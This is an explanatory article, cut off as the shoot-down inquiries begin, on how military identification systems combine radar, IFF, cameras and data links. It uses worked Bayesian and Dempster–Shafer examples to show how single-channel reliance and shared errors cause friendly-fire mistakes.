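# Reliance on a Single Sensor Channel in Automated Target Identification

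## How targets are identified and what a single channel is

In target identification, a weapon crew, or an automated system working for it, decides what a detected object is and which side it belongs to. The object may be an aircraft, ship, vehicle or missile, and it is often too far away to see, so the decision depends on other evidence. A channel is one route by which that evidence reaches the crew or system, such as a sensor, an identification signal, a database entry or a display. Single-channel reliance means identifying the object from one channel when other evidence is missing, ignored or in conflict with that channel.

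Two kinds of mistake can follow. A false hostile is a friendly or civilian object labeled as an enemy. A missed hostile is an enemy object that is labeled as friendly or harmless, or that nobody notices. A crew that demands more proof before firing makes fewer mistakes of the first kind but more of the second. *Avoiding Fratricide*, a chapter of a 1993 report on friendly fire by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, warns that very strict safeguards can reduce a force's effectiveness so much that its total losses rise. A second channel can reduce both kinds of mistake at once, but only if it adds evidence that the first channel did not already contain.

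### From an echo to a label

In an invented example, a ground radar guarding a port picks up an echo from 90 kilometres away. This step, called detection, establishes that something is there, at a certain range and bearing. As more echoes arrive, a computer links those that could come from one moving object into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and assigned label. The track soon shows an object at an altitude of 6,000 metres, flying towards the port at 210 metres per second, so it will arrive in about seven minutes.

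Long-range surveillance can sometimes follow an aircraft from the moment it leaves an enemy airfield, and few people would then dispute that it is an enemy. But *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, another chapter of the 1993 report, explains that the track can break. The radar may lose the aircraft behind a mountain or merge it with a friendly one flying close by. When a separate echo appears again, the radar data do not show where that aircraft took off.

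The next step is track matching, which means deciding whether reports from different sensors concern the same object. A ship's radar also reports something near the port's contact, and a radio reply may come back from the same direction. Software compares positions, courses and times, then joins the reports or keeps them separate. A wrong match attaches correct information to the wrong aircraft. This can still happen with modern equipment. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, a US test summary on the newest generation of identification equipment, lists false targets and track swapping among the defects found in tests.

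Classification then determines what kind of object has been detected, and identification determines whose it is. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes the sequence for a gunner looking through a thermal sight. The gunner must decide whether a small blob is a vehicle or a large warm rock, whether a vehicle has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank, and whether the tank is foreign-built. If allies are fighting alongside, the gunner must also decide whether a foreign-built tank belongs to them or to the enemy. Every question but the last concerns type, so a gunner can answer all the earlier ones correctly and still fire on an ally. The decision to attack is a separate, later step, because a correctly identified enemy may be out of range or less urgent than another.

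How much of this a person decides depends on the system and its settings. *FM 44-100-2*, a US Army air defence manual, describes a command system that operators can configure to classify, match and display tracks automatically, with human intervention "if necessary". Patriot, the Army's long-range surface-to-air missile system, uses a single radar set to detect, classify, identify and track contacts, and the crew can run identification in automatic or manual mode. A person may therefore weigh the evidence at several steps, or may first see a contact after the system has labelled it. To prevent friendly fire, the U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* calls for "great caution" when machines identify aircraft autonomously in air defence.

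### What the sensors can and cannot tell

An ordinary radar measures where an object is and how it moves. It shows little of the object's shape, because a typical pulse lasts about a microsecond, which makes it about 300 metres long. An airliner and a fighter are both far shorter than that, so each appears as a blob.

Two refinements get more information from a radar echo. The first uses the spinning blades of a jet engine, which shift the echo's frequency slightly in a pattern characteristic of the engine type. This pattern usually distinguishes fighters from transports, but it identifies only the engine, and different aircraft can share one. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* gives the example of the civilian Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport. The second refinement is a much shorter pulse. A five-nanosecond pulse is 1.5 metres long, short enough to pick out separate parts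 of an airframe. The resulting profile changes completely with the viewing angle, so the radar needs a catalogue of profiles showing every relevant aircraft from every side.

Cameras and thermal imagers resolve finer detail than radar because they use shorter wavelengths. The smallest angle an imaging device can resolve is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of its lens or antenna. For a radar with a wavelength of 3 centimetres and a one-metre antenna, that angle covers about 300 metres at a distance of 10 kilometres. For a thermal imager working at 10 micrometres through a 10-centimetre lens, it covers about one metre, and for a daylight camera with the same lens, about 5 centimetres. Smoke and rain can reverse this ranking, because infrared passes through some smoke that blocks visible light, and radar passes through rain that stops infrared. Imaging radars on aircraft resolve finer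 detail by combining echoes from many points along the flight path, as if one very long antenna had received them. Their images show how strongly each surface reflects radio waves, so paint and markings do not appear.

Even a sharp image may not show which side a tank or aircraft is on. In the 1991 Gulf War, Syria and France both fought on the American side, but Iraq had the same Soviet tanks as Syria and the same French-made aircraft as France.

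A data link only relays tracks and labels from other units, and the receiver usually has to trust them. *Avoiding Fratricide* compares this with artillery, which accepts a forward observer's identification with no way to confirm it. Links also drop information. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, from the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), assesses a 2013 exercise in which some command systems could not pass their identification data directly over Link 16, the standard military data link, because the services had not all adopted the same message format.

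Databases used to identify targets are either signature libraries or target lists. Signature libraries hold the radar, heat or radio characteristics of known equipment, and a sensor reading is hard to interpret without them. Target lists hold people, places and things that somebody has already assessed, so they cannot show who is at a listed place today. Appearing in a database also does not make something a lawful target. A US targeting manual, quoted in FAS's *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, requires that an entity's function be tied to the commander's objectives and that attacking it comply with the law of war.

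### IFF: what a reply shows and what silence shows

In identification friend or foe (IFF), an interrogator sends a radio question and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies with a code. The interrogator transmits at 1,030 megahertz in the direction the radar is pointing. The transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz, and the operator sees the reply beside the radar echo. The form of the question determines the mode. The table draws on *Identification Equipment*, a chapter of a US Navy training manual, and on the two test and technology assessments above.

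| Mode | Form of the question | What the reply carries | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | two pulses, 3 microseconds apart | one of 32 codes for a mission or general role | no |
| 2 | two pulses, 5 microseconds apart | one of 4,096 codes for a particular aircraft or ship | no |
| 3, or 3/A | two pulses, 8 microseconds apart | one of 4,096 codes for air traffic control, shared with civil aircraft | no |
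| C | two pulses, 21 microseconds apart | altitude, in steps of 100 feet | no |
| 4 | a coded train of pulses | confirmation of friendly status only | yes |
| 5 | a newer coded signal | friendly identification data; the successor to mode 4 | yes |

Some writers use Roman numerals for the modes. Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that Iranian military aircraft were known to send both Mode II and Mode III replies, so a civilian-style reply did not prove that an aircraft was civilian. Replies in modes 1, 2, 3 and C also share one format, so the equipment can tell them apart only by keeping a record of which query it has just sent.

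A valid reply in an encrypted mode is much stronger evidence that an aircraft is friendly than a reply in an unencrypted one. A mode 4 transponder replies only to a valid coded question, and a valid reply requires the current key. An enemy can try to record or guess replies, so a correct reply is not absolute proof, but few non-friendly aircraft will produce one.

Silence has many more explanations. The aircraft may be an enemy, a neutral without a military transponder, or a friend whose set is broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong code. *A Survey on Detection, Tracking, and Classification of Aerial Threats using Radars* (2022) adds that jamming can stop a friend's identification from getting through. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that over Vietnam they had turned off their IFF on entering enemy airspace, for fear that a stray interrogation signal would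 make it transmit and give them away. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Guidance on Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Altitude Reporting (Mode C) Control* (2026) orders crews who still switch off their altitude replies to stop, because the missing altitude harms identification and switching it off does not hide them as they believe.

Mode 5 still identifies only friends, but it removes one of these causes. Just before firing, a shooter can send a final interrogation that triggers a reply even from a transponder on standby. The benefit depends on nearly every friendly platform carrying the equipment, which is why NAVAIR's *Navy marks friend, foe identification system milestone* reports the production of the ten-thousandth Mode 5 transponder as a milestone.

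Official manuals differ in how they label an aircraft that does not respond. *Identification Equipment* tells sailors that such an aircraft is classed as either "unknown" or "hostile". *FM 44-46*, a US Army manual, gives the gunner of a shoulder-fired missile a more careful code of sounds, none of which means "enemy". Two beeps mean a positive friend in mode 4, one beep means a possible friend in mode 3, many beeps mean an unknown, and no beep means a malfunction.

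The rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to fire, determine when an unknown object is treated as hostile. Fighters defending an aircraft carrier presume that an approaching aircraft is hostile until it proves otherwise, because one attacker getting through could cripple the ship. Fighters defending a wide area in several layers presume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly, since the next layer can still stop it. The two forces therefore give opposite labels to an aircraft that does not reply, because they weigh the harm from a mistake differently. How much suspicion a missing reply should raise also depends on the base rate, the share of enemy objects among all those the system detects.

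### What a learned classifier's score means

In some systems, a learned classifier identifies the object type from sensor data. This is a program that assigns labels using patterns learned from example data rather than hand-written rules. It usually outputs a score for each type it knows. Suppose a classifier for aircraft images first computes raw values of 4 for "fighter", 1 for "transport" and 0 for "helicopter". A standard formula raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to each of these values and divides each result by the sum of the results. The scores are 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, and the display may show "fighter, 94%".

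The scores look like probabilities because the formula makes them positive and makes them add up to one, apart from rounding. But the formula doesn't take into account how often the classifier is right. If training had produced raw values twice as large (8, 2 and 0), the ranking would be the same but the top score would be above 0.99. A classifier is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 94 of every 100 objects scored at 0.94 are labeled correctly. Engineers can test calibration on examples held back from training and rescale the scores if necessary. The result holds for objects and conditions like those in the test, but a new camera, different weather or another mix of aircraft can make the scores inaccurate again.

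The list may also lack the object's true type. If the object is a large drone and the list has no entry for drones, the three scores still add up to one, and one of the three types still scores highest. Even when "fighter" is correct, it gives only the type of aircraft, not whose it is.

### Fault, ambiguity and conflict

Crews and engineers use "bad data" to describe three situations that call for different remedies. To help tell them apart, one can divide the probability of a piece of evidence if the object is hostile by its probability if the object is not.

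A channel is faulty when it does not work the way its user thinks it does. The user then applies the wrong ratio, often with full confidence. The simplest example is a transponder without power. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that some power failures in that aircraft's IFF might not show in the cockpit. Interrogating the same transponder again will not get a reply, so only a test of the equipment or evidence from another source can reveal the fault.

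Data are ambiguous when the channel works but its evidence fits more than one kind of object about equally well, so the ratio is close to one. The radar data on the port's contact are ambiguous because a speed of 210 metres per second suits a jet transport as well as a fighter. A better radar would measure the speed more exactly but still not distinguish between the two, so the crew needs a different kind of evidence.

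Channels conflict when one gives strong evidence that a target is hostile and another gives strong evidence that it isn't. One of them may be faulty, or both may be accurate but describe two different aircraft that track matching has wrongly joined. Averaging the channels into a middling score hides the conflict, which is the crew's most useful warning that something is wrong.

One of the three can lead to another. For example, if a friendly transponder fails, the gunner receives no reply. The lack of a reply is ambiguous, but under a strict rule of engagement the target is then labeled hostile.

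### When the fused display becomes the single channel

Sensor fusion combines evidence from several sensors into one estimate or label, and the case for it is strong. According to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, the US services agreed that no single measurement could identify an enemy and they needed a composite picture from many sources. The US Air Force also wants data from ground, air, sea and space sensors in one common picture, but the difficulty lies in what information reaches the operator's screen.

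In the port example, the contact could be a friendly transport whose transponder has lost power. The port's battery sends a Mode 4 interrogation and gets no reply. Its software treats approaching aircraft that don't reply as hostile, so it labels the track hostile and sends the label over the data link. The ship offshore matches this track to its own radar contact, adopts the label and sends its version back. The port's screen now shows one red symbol with two reporting units.

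The commander sees a shore battery and a ship agree that an aircraft is hostile. Their two radars agree on where the aircraft is but don't show whose it is. The only evidence of hostility is one missing reply, counted twice. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault or belief makes two apparently separate channels wrong together.

A thermal camera on the ship might pick out the broad wing and four engines of a transport, but if the fusion software gives the camera a low weight, the symbol on the commander's display stays red. The system then has evidence against its own label that the commander cannot see. The display is therefore the commander's only channel, however many sensors feed it.

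Designers have good reason to condense sensor data, since a crew with seven minutes and many tracks cannot study every raw signal. Dstl's *SAPIENT Interface Control Document*, a British defence standard for connecting autonomous sensors to fusion software, lists lower operator workload among its principles. But a line beside the symbol reading "IFF: no reply; camera: transport; ship's label: copied from port" would take seconds to read and would show the commander that the hostile label is based only on the missing IFF reply.

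## What probability theory says about one channel and several

When friendly objects vastly outnumber enemy ones, a channel can be right about 99.9% of friendly objects and still be wrong about most of the objects it reports as hostile. Bayes' rule shows how large this effect is, and it is easiest to use with odds. If there is one enemy for every four friends, the odds that an object is an enemy are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, or 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.20.

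In odds form, the rule is:

odds after a report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the object is an enemy, divided by its probability if the object is a friend. The rule follows from counting. The number of enemies times the share of them that draw the report, divided by the same product for friends, gives the odds that an object that drew the report is an enemy.

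### One report, then two

The Defense Science Board (2005), a US advisory committee, gave a ratio of 4,000 friendly objects, including civilian ones, to every enemy for Patriot units in the 2003 Iraq war. Suppose a system encounters that ratio, and its radar channel reports "hostile" for 99% of enemies and 0.1% of friends (both rates are invented).

- Odds before the report: 1 / 4,000 = 0.00025
- Likelihood ratio: 0.99 / 0.001 = 990
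- Odds after the report: 0.00025 × 990 = 0.2475
- Probability of an enemy: 0.2475 / 1.2475 = 0.198, or about 20%

Among 4 million friends and 1,000 enemies, the radar reports 4,000 friends and 990 enemies as hostile. Only 990 of those 4,990 objects, or about 20%, are enemies. The 99% figure is the share of enemies that the radar reports as hostile, and a crew that reads it as the chance that a reported object is an enemy will be badly wrong.

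If a thermal camera with the same error rates as the radar also reports "hostile", and its errors are independent of the radar's, the two likelihood ratios multiply.

- Combined likelihood ratio: 990 × 990 = 980,100
- Odds after both reports: 980,100 / 4,000 = 245
- Probability of an enemy: 245 / 246 = 0.996, or about 99.6%

In whole objects, the camera also reports 4 of the 4,000 wrongly reported friends as hostile, and 980 of the 990 enemies.

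If the camera has a clear view of the object and does not report "hostile", the ratio is 0.01 / 0.999, or about 0.01. The odds fall to 0.0025 and the probability to about 0.25%. If cloud blocks the camera, and cloud is as likely in front of a friend as in front of an enemy, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 20%.

One good channel can be enough where enemies are common. With ten friends per enemy, a single radar report gives odds of 990 / 10 = 99 to 1 that the target is an enemy, or a probability of 99%.

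### When false alarms share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the channels err independently. For friendly targets, a false alarm from the radar must not make a false alarm from the camera more likely, and the same must hold for misses on enemy targets.

Suppose instead that a tenth of each channel's false alarms come from a cause that affects both, such as a wrong entry in a shared signature library. For a friendly object, that cause produces two false reports with probability 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The remaining false alarms coincide by chance with probability 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081.

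- Both report "hostile" for a friend: 0.0001 + 0.00000081 = 0.00010081
- Both report "hostile" for an enemy: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801
- Combined likelihood ratio: 0.9801 / 0.00010081 = 9,722
- Odds after both reports: 9,722 / 4,000 = 2.43
- Probability of an enemy: 2.43 / 3.43 = 0.709, or about 71%

The number of friends that both channels report as hostile has risen from 4 to about 403 in 4 million. Smaller and larger shared portions give these results:

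| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Probability of an enemy after two "hostile" reports |
|---|---|
| none | 99.6% |
| 1% | 96% |
| 10% | 71% |
| 50% | 33% |
| all | 20% |

The last row is the port example, in which the ship had only copied the shore battery's label.

When a tenth of the false alarms are shared, the camera's agreement with a radar report of "hostile" multiplies the odds by only 9.8, instead of 990. Better optics would hardly help, because nearly all the joint errors come from the library. A third channel that uses the same library would leave the probability at 71%. Correcting the library entry, or adding a channel that does not use it, would help a great deal.

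Ralston's *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (1999), written for the US Institute for Defense Analyses, similarly warns that a label on a command network may derive from an earlier sighting by the same type of sensor the crew is now using. Ralston also calculates the benefit of independent channels. With four mediocre sensors, a system set to catch half of all enemies labels about 1% of friends hostile. Adding three more mediocre sensors reduces this to about 0.2%, provided their errors are unrelated to those of the first four.

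### How much an IFF silence is worth

A missing IFF reply has a likelihood ratio, like any other evidence. If no enemy can produce a valid encrypted reply, every enemy is silent, and the ratio is 1 divided by the share of friends that fail to reply. The table shows how strongly the ratio depends on that share.

| Friends that fail to reply | Likelihood ratio of silence | Probability of an enemy, 4,000 friends per enemy | Probability of an enemy, 10 friends per enemy |
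|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% | 99% |
| 1% | 100 | 2.4% | 91% |
| 5% | 20 | 0.5% | 67% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 0.08% | 25% |

The share of silent friends has to include failures of both the transponder and the interrogator. If 2% of friendly transponders and 3% of interrogators fail, both work with probability 0.98 × 0.97 = 0.951, so about 4.9% of friends are silent and the ratio is about 20. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" in the 2003 war, so a crew there had reason to use one of the lower rows.

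A second station that also gets no reply adds less evidence than the first, because both depend on the same transponder. If the two interrogators fail independently, a friend is silent to both stations when its transponder is dead (0.02), or when the transponder works and both interrogators fail (0.98 × 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.0009). The combined likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.0209, or about 48, whereas multiplying 20 by 20 would give 400. With 4,000 friends per enemy, the probability that the target is an enemy is about 1.2%, but using the ratio of 400 would give about 9%.

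When the crew's interrogator has failed completely, friends and enemies are equally silent, so the ratio is 1. A crew can sometimes notice this because every aircraft stops replying at once.

A missing reply can also weaken the evidence from a whole suite of sensors. In a hypothetical performance table by Ralston, 40% of friends and 90% of enemies give no reply, so silence is only 2.25 times as likely from an enemy as from a friend. That result is worth combining with others, but it is far too weak to justify a hostile label by itself.

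### Voting rules

Many systems and crews use simple rules instead of calculating odds explicitly. The table shows how three such rules perform on channels with the error rates from the worked example. The shared-cause column assumes that a tenth of the false alarms occur in all channels at once.

| Rule | False-hostile rate, independent channels | False-hostile rate, shared cause | Missed-hostile rate, independent channels |
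|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% |
| Fire if either of two reports "hostile" | 0.2% | 0.19% | 0.01% |
| Fire only if both do | 0.0001% | 0.0101% | 1.99% |
| Fire if two of three do | 0.0003% | 0.0102% | 0.03% |

Under "either", a friend is safe only if both channels are right, so the false-hostile rate is 1 − 0.999². An enemy escapes only if both channels miss it, so the missed-hostile rate is 0.01². Under "both", the false-hostile rate is 0.001², but an enemy escapes if either channel misses it, so the missed-hostile rate is 1 − 0.99². Under "two of three", exactly two channels can be wrong in three ways, and all three can be wrong at once, so the false-hostile rate is 3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³. The missed-hostile rate has the same form, with 0.01 in place of 0.001 and 0.99 in place of 0.999.

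"Two of three" does better than a single channel on both errors, which is the argument for buying a third sensor. But if false hostiles share a cause, its advantage on that error shrinks from a factor of more than 300 to about 10. Misses can share a cause too. If smoke that blinds both channels causes a tenth of each channel's misses, the missed-hostile rate under the "either" rule rises from 0.01% to about 0.11%.

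Voting also gives every channel the same weight. Ralston improves on this with four sources: IFF, visual observation, automatic recognition of the aircraft type and a command network. Their possible outputs form 54 combinations, and a firing rule specifies whether to fire for each one, which allows about 10¹⁶ different rules. Ralston ranks the combinations by likelihood ratio and adds them to the firing list one at a time, starting with the highest. This leaves only 55 rules, from "never fire" to "always fire". No other rule can fire on more enemies than one of these does without also firing on more friends.

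Rules written in words can violate that ranking. One of Ralston's examples permits firing only if the observer or the recognition system indicates "hostile" and neither IFF nor the network indicates "friend". With the invented performance figures, this rule permits firing when the observer reports "friend", the recognition system indicates "hostile", IFF gets no reply and the network has no label. The ratio in that case is 0.2 × 6 × 2.25 × 3 = 8.1. The rule forbids firing when the other three sources all indicate "hostile" and IFF gets a reply, although the ratio is higher, at 5 × 6 × 4 / 6 = 20. The veto makes sense only if a reply is better evidence of a friend than Ralston's table assumes, as a valid encrypted reply normally is.

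### The firing threshold

How probable an enemy must be before firing is worthwhile depends on the costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability that the object is an enemy, *F* the cost of firing on a friend and *M* the cost of letting an enemy through. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Firing is cheaper when

*p* / (1 − *p*) > *F* / *M*

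If the errors cost the same, the crew should fire above 50%. Combined with Bayes' rule, the condition becomes

likelihood ratio > friends per enemy × *F* / *M*

In the worked example, one report has a likelihood ratio of 990. With 4,000 friends per enemy, that report justifies firing only if missing an enemy is at least four times as bad as shooting down a friend. If a commander judges that shooting down a friend is ten times worse than missing an enemy, firing requires a ratio of at least 40,000. Two independent reports have a combined ratio of 980,100, which justifies firing, but two reports that share a tenth of their false alarms have a combined ratio of only 9,722, which does not.

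The threshold can also exceed the strongest evidence the sensors can produce. Ralston gives an example with invented costs in which 90% of aircraft are friends and a hostile label requires a likelihood ratio of 81. The strongest possible evidence from the four sources is 2.25 × 5 × 6 × 4 = 270, so some combinations qualify, and the system labels about 13% of enemies and 0.06% of friends hostile. If friends make up 99% of aircraft, as they might after several days of a successful air campaign, the required ratio rises to 891, even though each sensor works as well as before. No combination reaches that ratio, so the least costly rule is never to use the hostile label.

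A crew can also wait for more evidence. Take the object with one hostile report and a 20% chance of being an enemy, and suppose that missing an enemy would be ten times as bad as shooting down a friend (*M* = 10*F*), perhaps because a crowded ship is the likely target. The expected loss is 0.80*F* from firing at once and 1.98*F* from never firing. Waiting for a report from an independent camera reduces it to about 0.02*F* if the enemy cannot strike in the meantime.

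Let *d* be the chance that an enemy, if the object is one, strikes before the camera reports. The expected cost of waiting is then

1.98*F* × (*d* + 0.01 × (1 − *d*)) + 0.80*F* × 0.001

The first part covers an enemy that strikes during the wait or that the camera misses, and the second covers a friend that the camera also reports as hostile. Waiting is better until *d* reaches about 40%. If the camera shares a tenth of its false alarms with the radar, this threshold drops to about 36%, because the camera's report is less informative.

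Firing on weak evidence can therefore be rational when a missed enemy would do great harm and no further evidence can arrive in time. But a crew that follows this policy with these numbers will shoot down about four friendly aircraft for every enemy. A short deadline alone does not justify firing. In the port example the aircraft is seven minutes away, so if the camera needs 30 seconds, *d* is close to zero and the crew should wait.

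### Bayesian combination in identification systems

Real systems usually distinguish more than two kinds of object, but the method is the same. For each kind, the system multiplies the base rate by the likelihood of each report given that kind, then divides by the total across all kinds so that the probabilities add up to one. Some newer systems use a neural network trained to combine sensor data instead of storing these likelihoods explicitly.

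NATO has standardized a Bayesian method as the Identification Data Combining Process (STANAG 4162). Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* describes its stages. For each source, one table gives the probability of every possible declaration given each kind of object the source can distinguish. A mapping table then links those kinds to the classes the commander cares about.

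To see why the mapping matters, suppose a radar declares "engine X" for 90% of aircraft that have this engine and 5% of those that do not. Suppose also that 60% of enemy aircraft and 2% of friendly ones have it.

- Declaration for an enemy: 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.56
- Declaration for a friend: 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.067
- Likelihood ratio: 0.56 / 0.067 = 8.4

The radar recognizes engines well but provides only modest evidence of allegiance. If an ally buys aircraft with the same engine, the mapping table changes and the ratio falls, even though the radar has not changed.

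Under the NATO process, stations can exchange likelihoods as well as finished labels. Exchanging likelihoods lets the receiver apply its own base rate and avoids counting the sender's twice, but two stations can still pass on the same IFF silence as separate evidence. NATO's *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009), since replaced by a newer edition, has a chapter on fusion options for dependent sources.

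In *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities*, Stroscher and Schneider describe a prototype for aircraft that they built from a draft of the standard. The prototype combines local and remote data, then gives the operator a recommendation with an explanation.

### Dempster–Shafer theory and Zadeh's example

Bayesian combination needs a base rate, even when no sound estimate exists. Denœux (2026), in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, questions the use of a single probability distribution when information is scarce or comes from expert judgement. The usual remedy is to treat all possibilities as equally likely, but the result depends on how the possibilities are described. Suppose a crew knows only that an aircraft's speed is between 100 and 300 metres per second. If all speeds are equally likely, the chance that it exceeds 200 is 50%. If all travel times over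 a given distance are equally likely, that chance is 25%.

Dempster–Shafer theory allows a source to assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. A camera might assign 0.7 to "hostile" and 0.3 to "hostile or friendly", where the 0.3 reflects a lack of evidence either way. The belief in "hostile" is 0.7, the total that definitely supports it, and its plausibility is 1, the total compatible with it. "Friendly" has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.3.

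Dempster's rule combines two sources by multiplying every assignment of one by every assignment of the other. It gives each product to whatever the two assignments have in common, or discards it if they have nothing in common. The total discarded is the conflict, *K*, and the rule divides everything that remains by 1 − *K* so that the results again add up to one.

The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh criticized the last step, known as normalization, with an example about two doctors diagnosing the same patient. One gives a 99% chance of meningitis and the other a 99% chance of concussion, and both give a 1% chance of a brain tumour.

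| Pair of diagnoses | Product | Common diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| meningitis and concussion | 0.9801 | none |
| meningitis and tumour | 0.0099 | none |
| tumour and concussion | 0.0099 | none |
| tumour and tumour | 0.0001 | tumour |

The rule discards the conflict of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, so the tumour becomes certain. If a radar gave 99% to "fighter" and 1% to "helicopter", and a camera gave 99% to "transport" and 1% to "helicopter", the fused display would show the crew a helicopter at 100%, with no sign that the sensors had disagreed.

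*A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (Zadeh, 1986) reinterprets the theory in terms of database tables, and *On the Combinability of Evidence in the Dempster-Shafer Theory* (Zadeh and Ralescu, 2013) uses this approach to examine when combining evidence is legitimate. Each table has a row for each individual and a column for each source, and each entry lists the possibilities that the source allows for that individual. Two sources are combinable only if some such table exists in which the two entries in every row overlap. The doctors' diagnoses fail this test because "meningitis" overlaps with nothing the other doctor allows. For a weapon crew, being told that the sources cannot be combined would be more useful than a confident identification of the target as a helicopter.

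Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. *Zadeh Example*, a worked guide to a statistics package, credits Rolf Haenni with this argument in 2005. Each doctor gave the other's preferred diagnosis a probability of exactly zero, which rules it out whatever anyone else finds. The guide instead assumes that at least one doctor is right. "Meningitis or concussion" then gets 0.98, and the plausibility of a tumour is about 0.02.

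The reply is strong, because ordinary Bayesian multiplication gives the same absurd answer with equal base rates and the same zeros. If each doctor moves one percentage point from the favoured diagnosis to the one they had excluded, meningitis and concussion each get a product of 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0098, against 0.0001 for the tumour. The tumour's probability drops from 100% to about 0.5%. If an engineer enters zero for the probability that a sensor mistakes a transport for a fighter, a "fighter" report from that sensor rules out a transport, whatever the other sensors report.

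Other researchers changed the rule. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several versions for doctors who assign 90% and 10%. Dempster's rule still makes the tumour certain. Yager's rule gives the tumour 1% and moves the other 99% to "any of the three", while Dubois and Prade's rule gives 81% to "meningitis or concussion". Either of the last two results would keep the disagreement visible on a crew's display. But Martin, in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, argues that *K* is not really a measure of conflict. Two sources that both assign 50% to "fighter" and 50% to "transport" agree completely, yet *K* is 0.5 because two of the four equal products pair "fighter" with "transport".

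Dezert, Tchamova and Han tried to settle the dispute with an electrical circuit in *A Real Z-box Experiment for Testing Zadeh's Example*. Two branches sent current through three lamps in the same proportions as the doctors' opinions. With both branches on, the lamps received about 45%, 45% and 10% of the current, which is the average of the two opinions and contradicts Dempster's rule. Currents in such a circuit add up, so the result had to be an average, but this does not show that evidence should combine in the same way. Averaging would also lose the benefit of a second channel. In the worked example, two separate probabilities of 20% would average to 20%, although the two reports together justify 99.6%.

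A different example in the same paper is more troubling for sensor fusion. Put in terms of aircraft, a camera assigns 0.7 to "fighter" and 0.3 to "fighter or bomber". A radar assigns 0.8 to "transport" and 0.1 to "fighter or bomber", and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. Dempster's rule returns exactly the camera's figures, 0.7 and 0.3. Because the camera has ruled out "transport", the rule discards the radar's main evidence as conflict, and the system still relies on a single channel despite having two sensors. If the camera instead leaves 5% of its belief uncommitted, "transport" gets about 17% after fusion.

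In a memoir for the fortieth anniversary of the founding book of Dempster-Shafer theory, Shafer answers critics who said that Dempster's rule relies on an intuitive judgement that sources are independent. Shafer argues that Bayesian updating needs the same kind of judgement, which the user must make because the mathematics cannot supply it. The worked example supports this, since Bayes' rule alone cannot determine whether two reports justify a probability of 99.6% or 71%.

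The weight a report deserves also depends on how it came to be sent. Shafer's *Response to the Discussion of Belief Functions* gives the example of three prisoners, each equally likely to be the one executed. One of them, Art, persuades a guard to name another prisoner who will go free, and the guard names Carl. Art's risk stays at one third, rather than rising to one half, if the guard chooses at random when both of the others will go free, because the guard could always have named someone. Similarly, if a commander asks a ship for anything that confirms a hostile label and the ship sends only details that fit, those details deserve less weight than they would in a full account of what the ship observed.

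### Error rates and dependence in combat

All these calculations need measured inputs. Ralston considers sensor performance the most critical input and probably the hardest to obtain, because it changes with range, altitude and viewing angle, and no test program is likely to cover every case. Ralston suggests using the consensus of an expert panel in the interim, but the calculations would not expose errors in the panel's estimates.

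Showing that an error rate is very low takes many trials. If a channel produces no false alarms in *n* independent trials on friendly aircraft, testers can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3 / *n*. They therefore need about 3,000 trials without a false alarm to support the 0.1% rate in the worked example, and about 3 million to support the one-in-a-million rate for both channels together.

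Dependence between channels is even harder to detect. If a tenth of the false alarms share a cause, about one friendly aircraft in 10,000 gets a false report from both channels. A test with 3,000 friendly aircraft has a 74% chance of including no such case. Testers could then measure each channel accurately, see no case where both were wrong, and multiply the ratios as if the channels were independent.

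Combat can also create dependence between channels that was absent on the test range. Jamming may degrade several sensors at once. Crew members who have just heard that an attack is coming may read an unclear radar track and an unclear radio message in the same way, so one expectation produces two apparently separate reports.

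## Inquiries into two shoot-downs by warships

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus crossing the Persian Gulf to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024 another US cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one. Both ships carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once by radar and displays them in a control room called the combat information centre. In each case somebody in the force had evidence that the target was not an enemy, and official investigators tried to work out why the ships fired anyway.

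### Seven minutes aboard Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty investigated the first case for US Central Command, which ran American operations in the Gulf. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains his findings and comments from General George Crist, who headed Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Vincennes's computers had recorded what the radar measured and which buttons many of the operators pressed, so Fogarty could compare the crew's memories with the data on their consoles.

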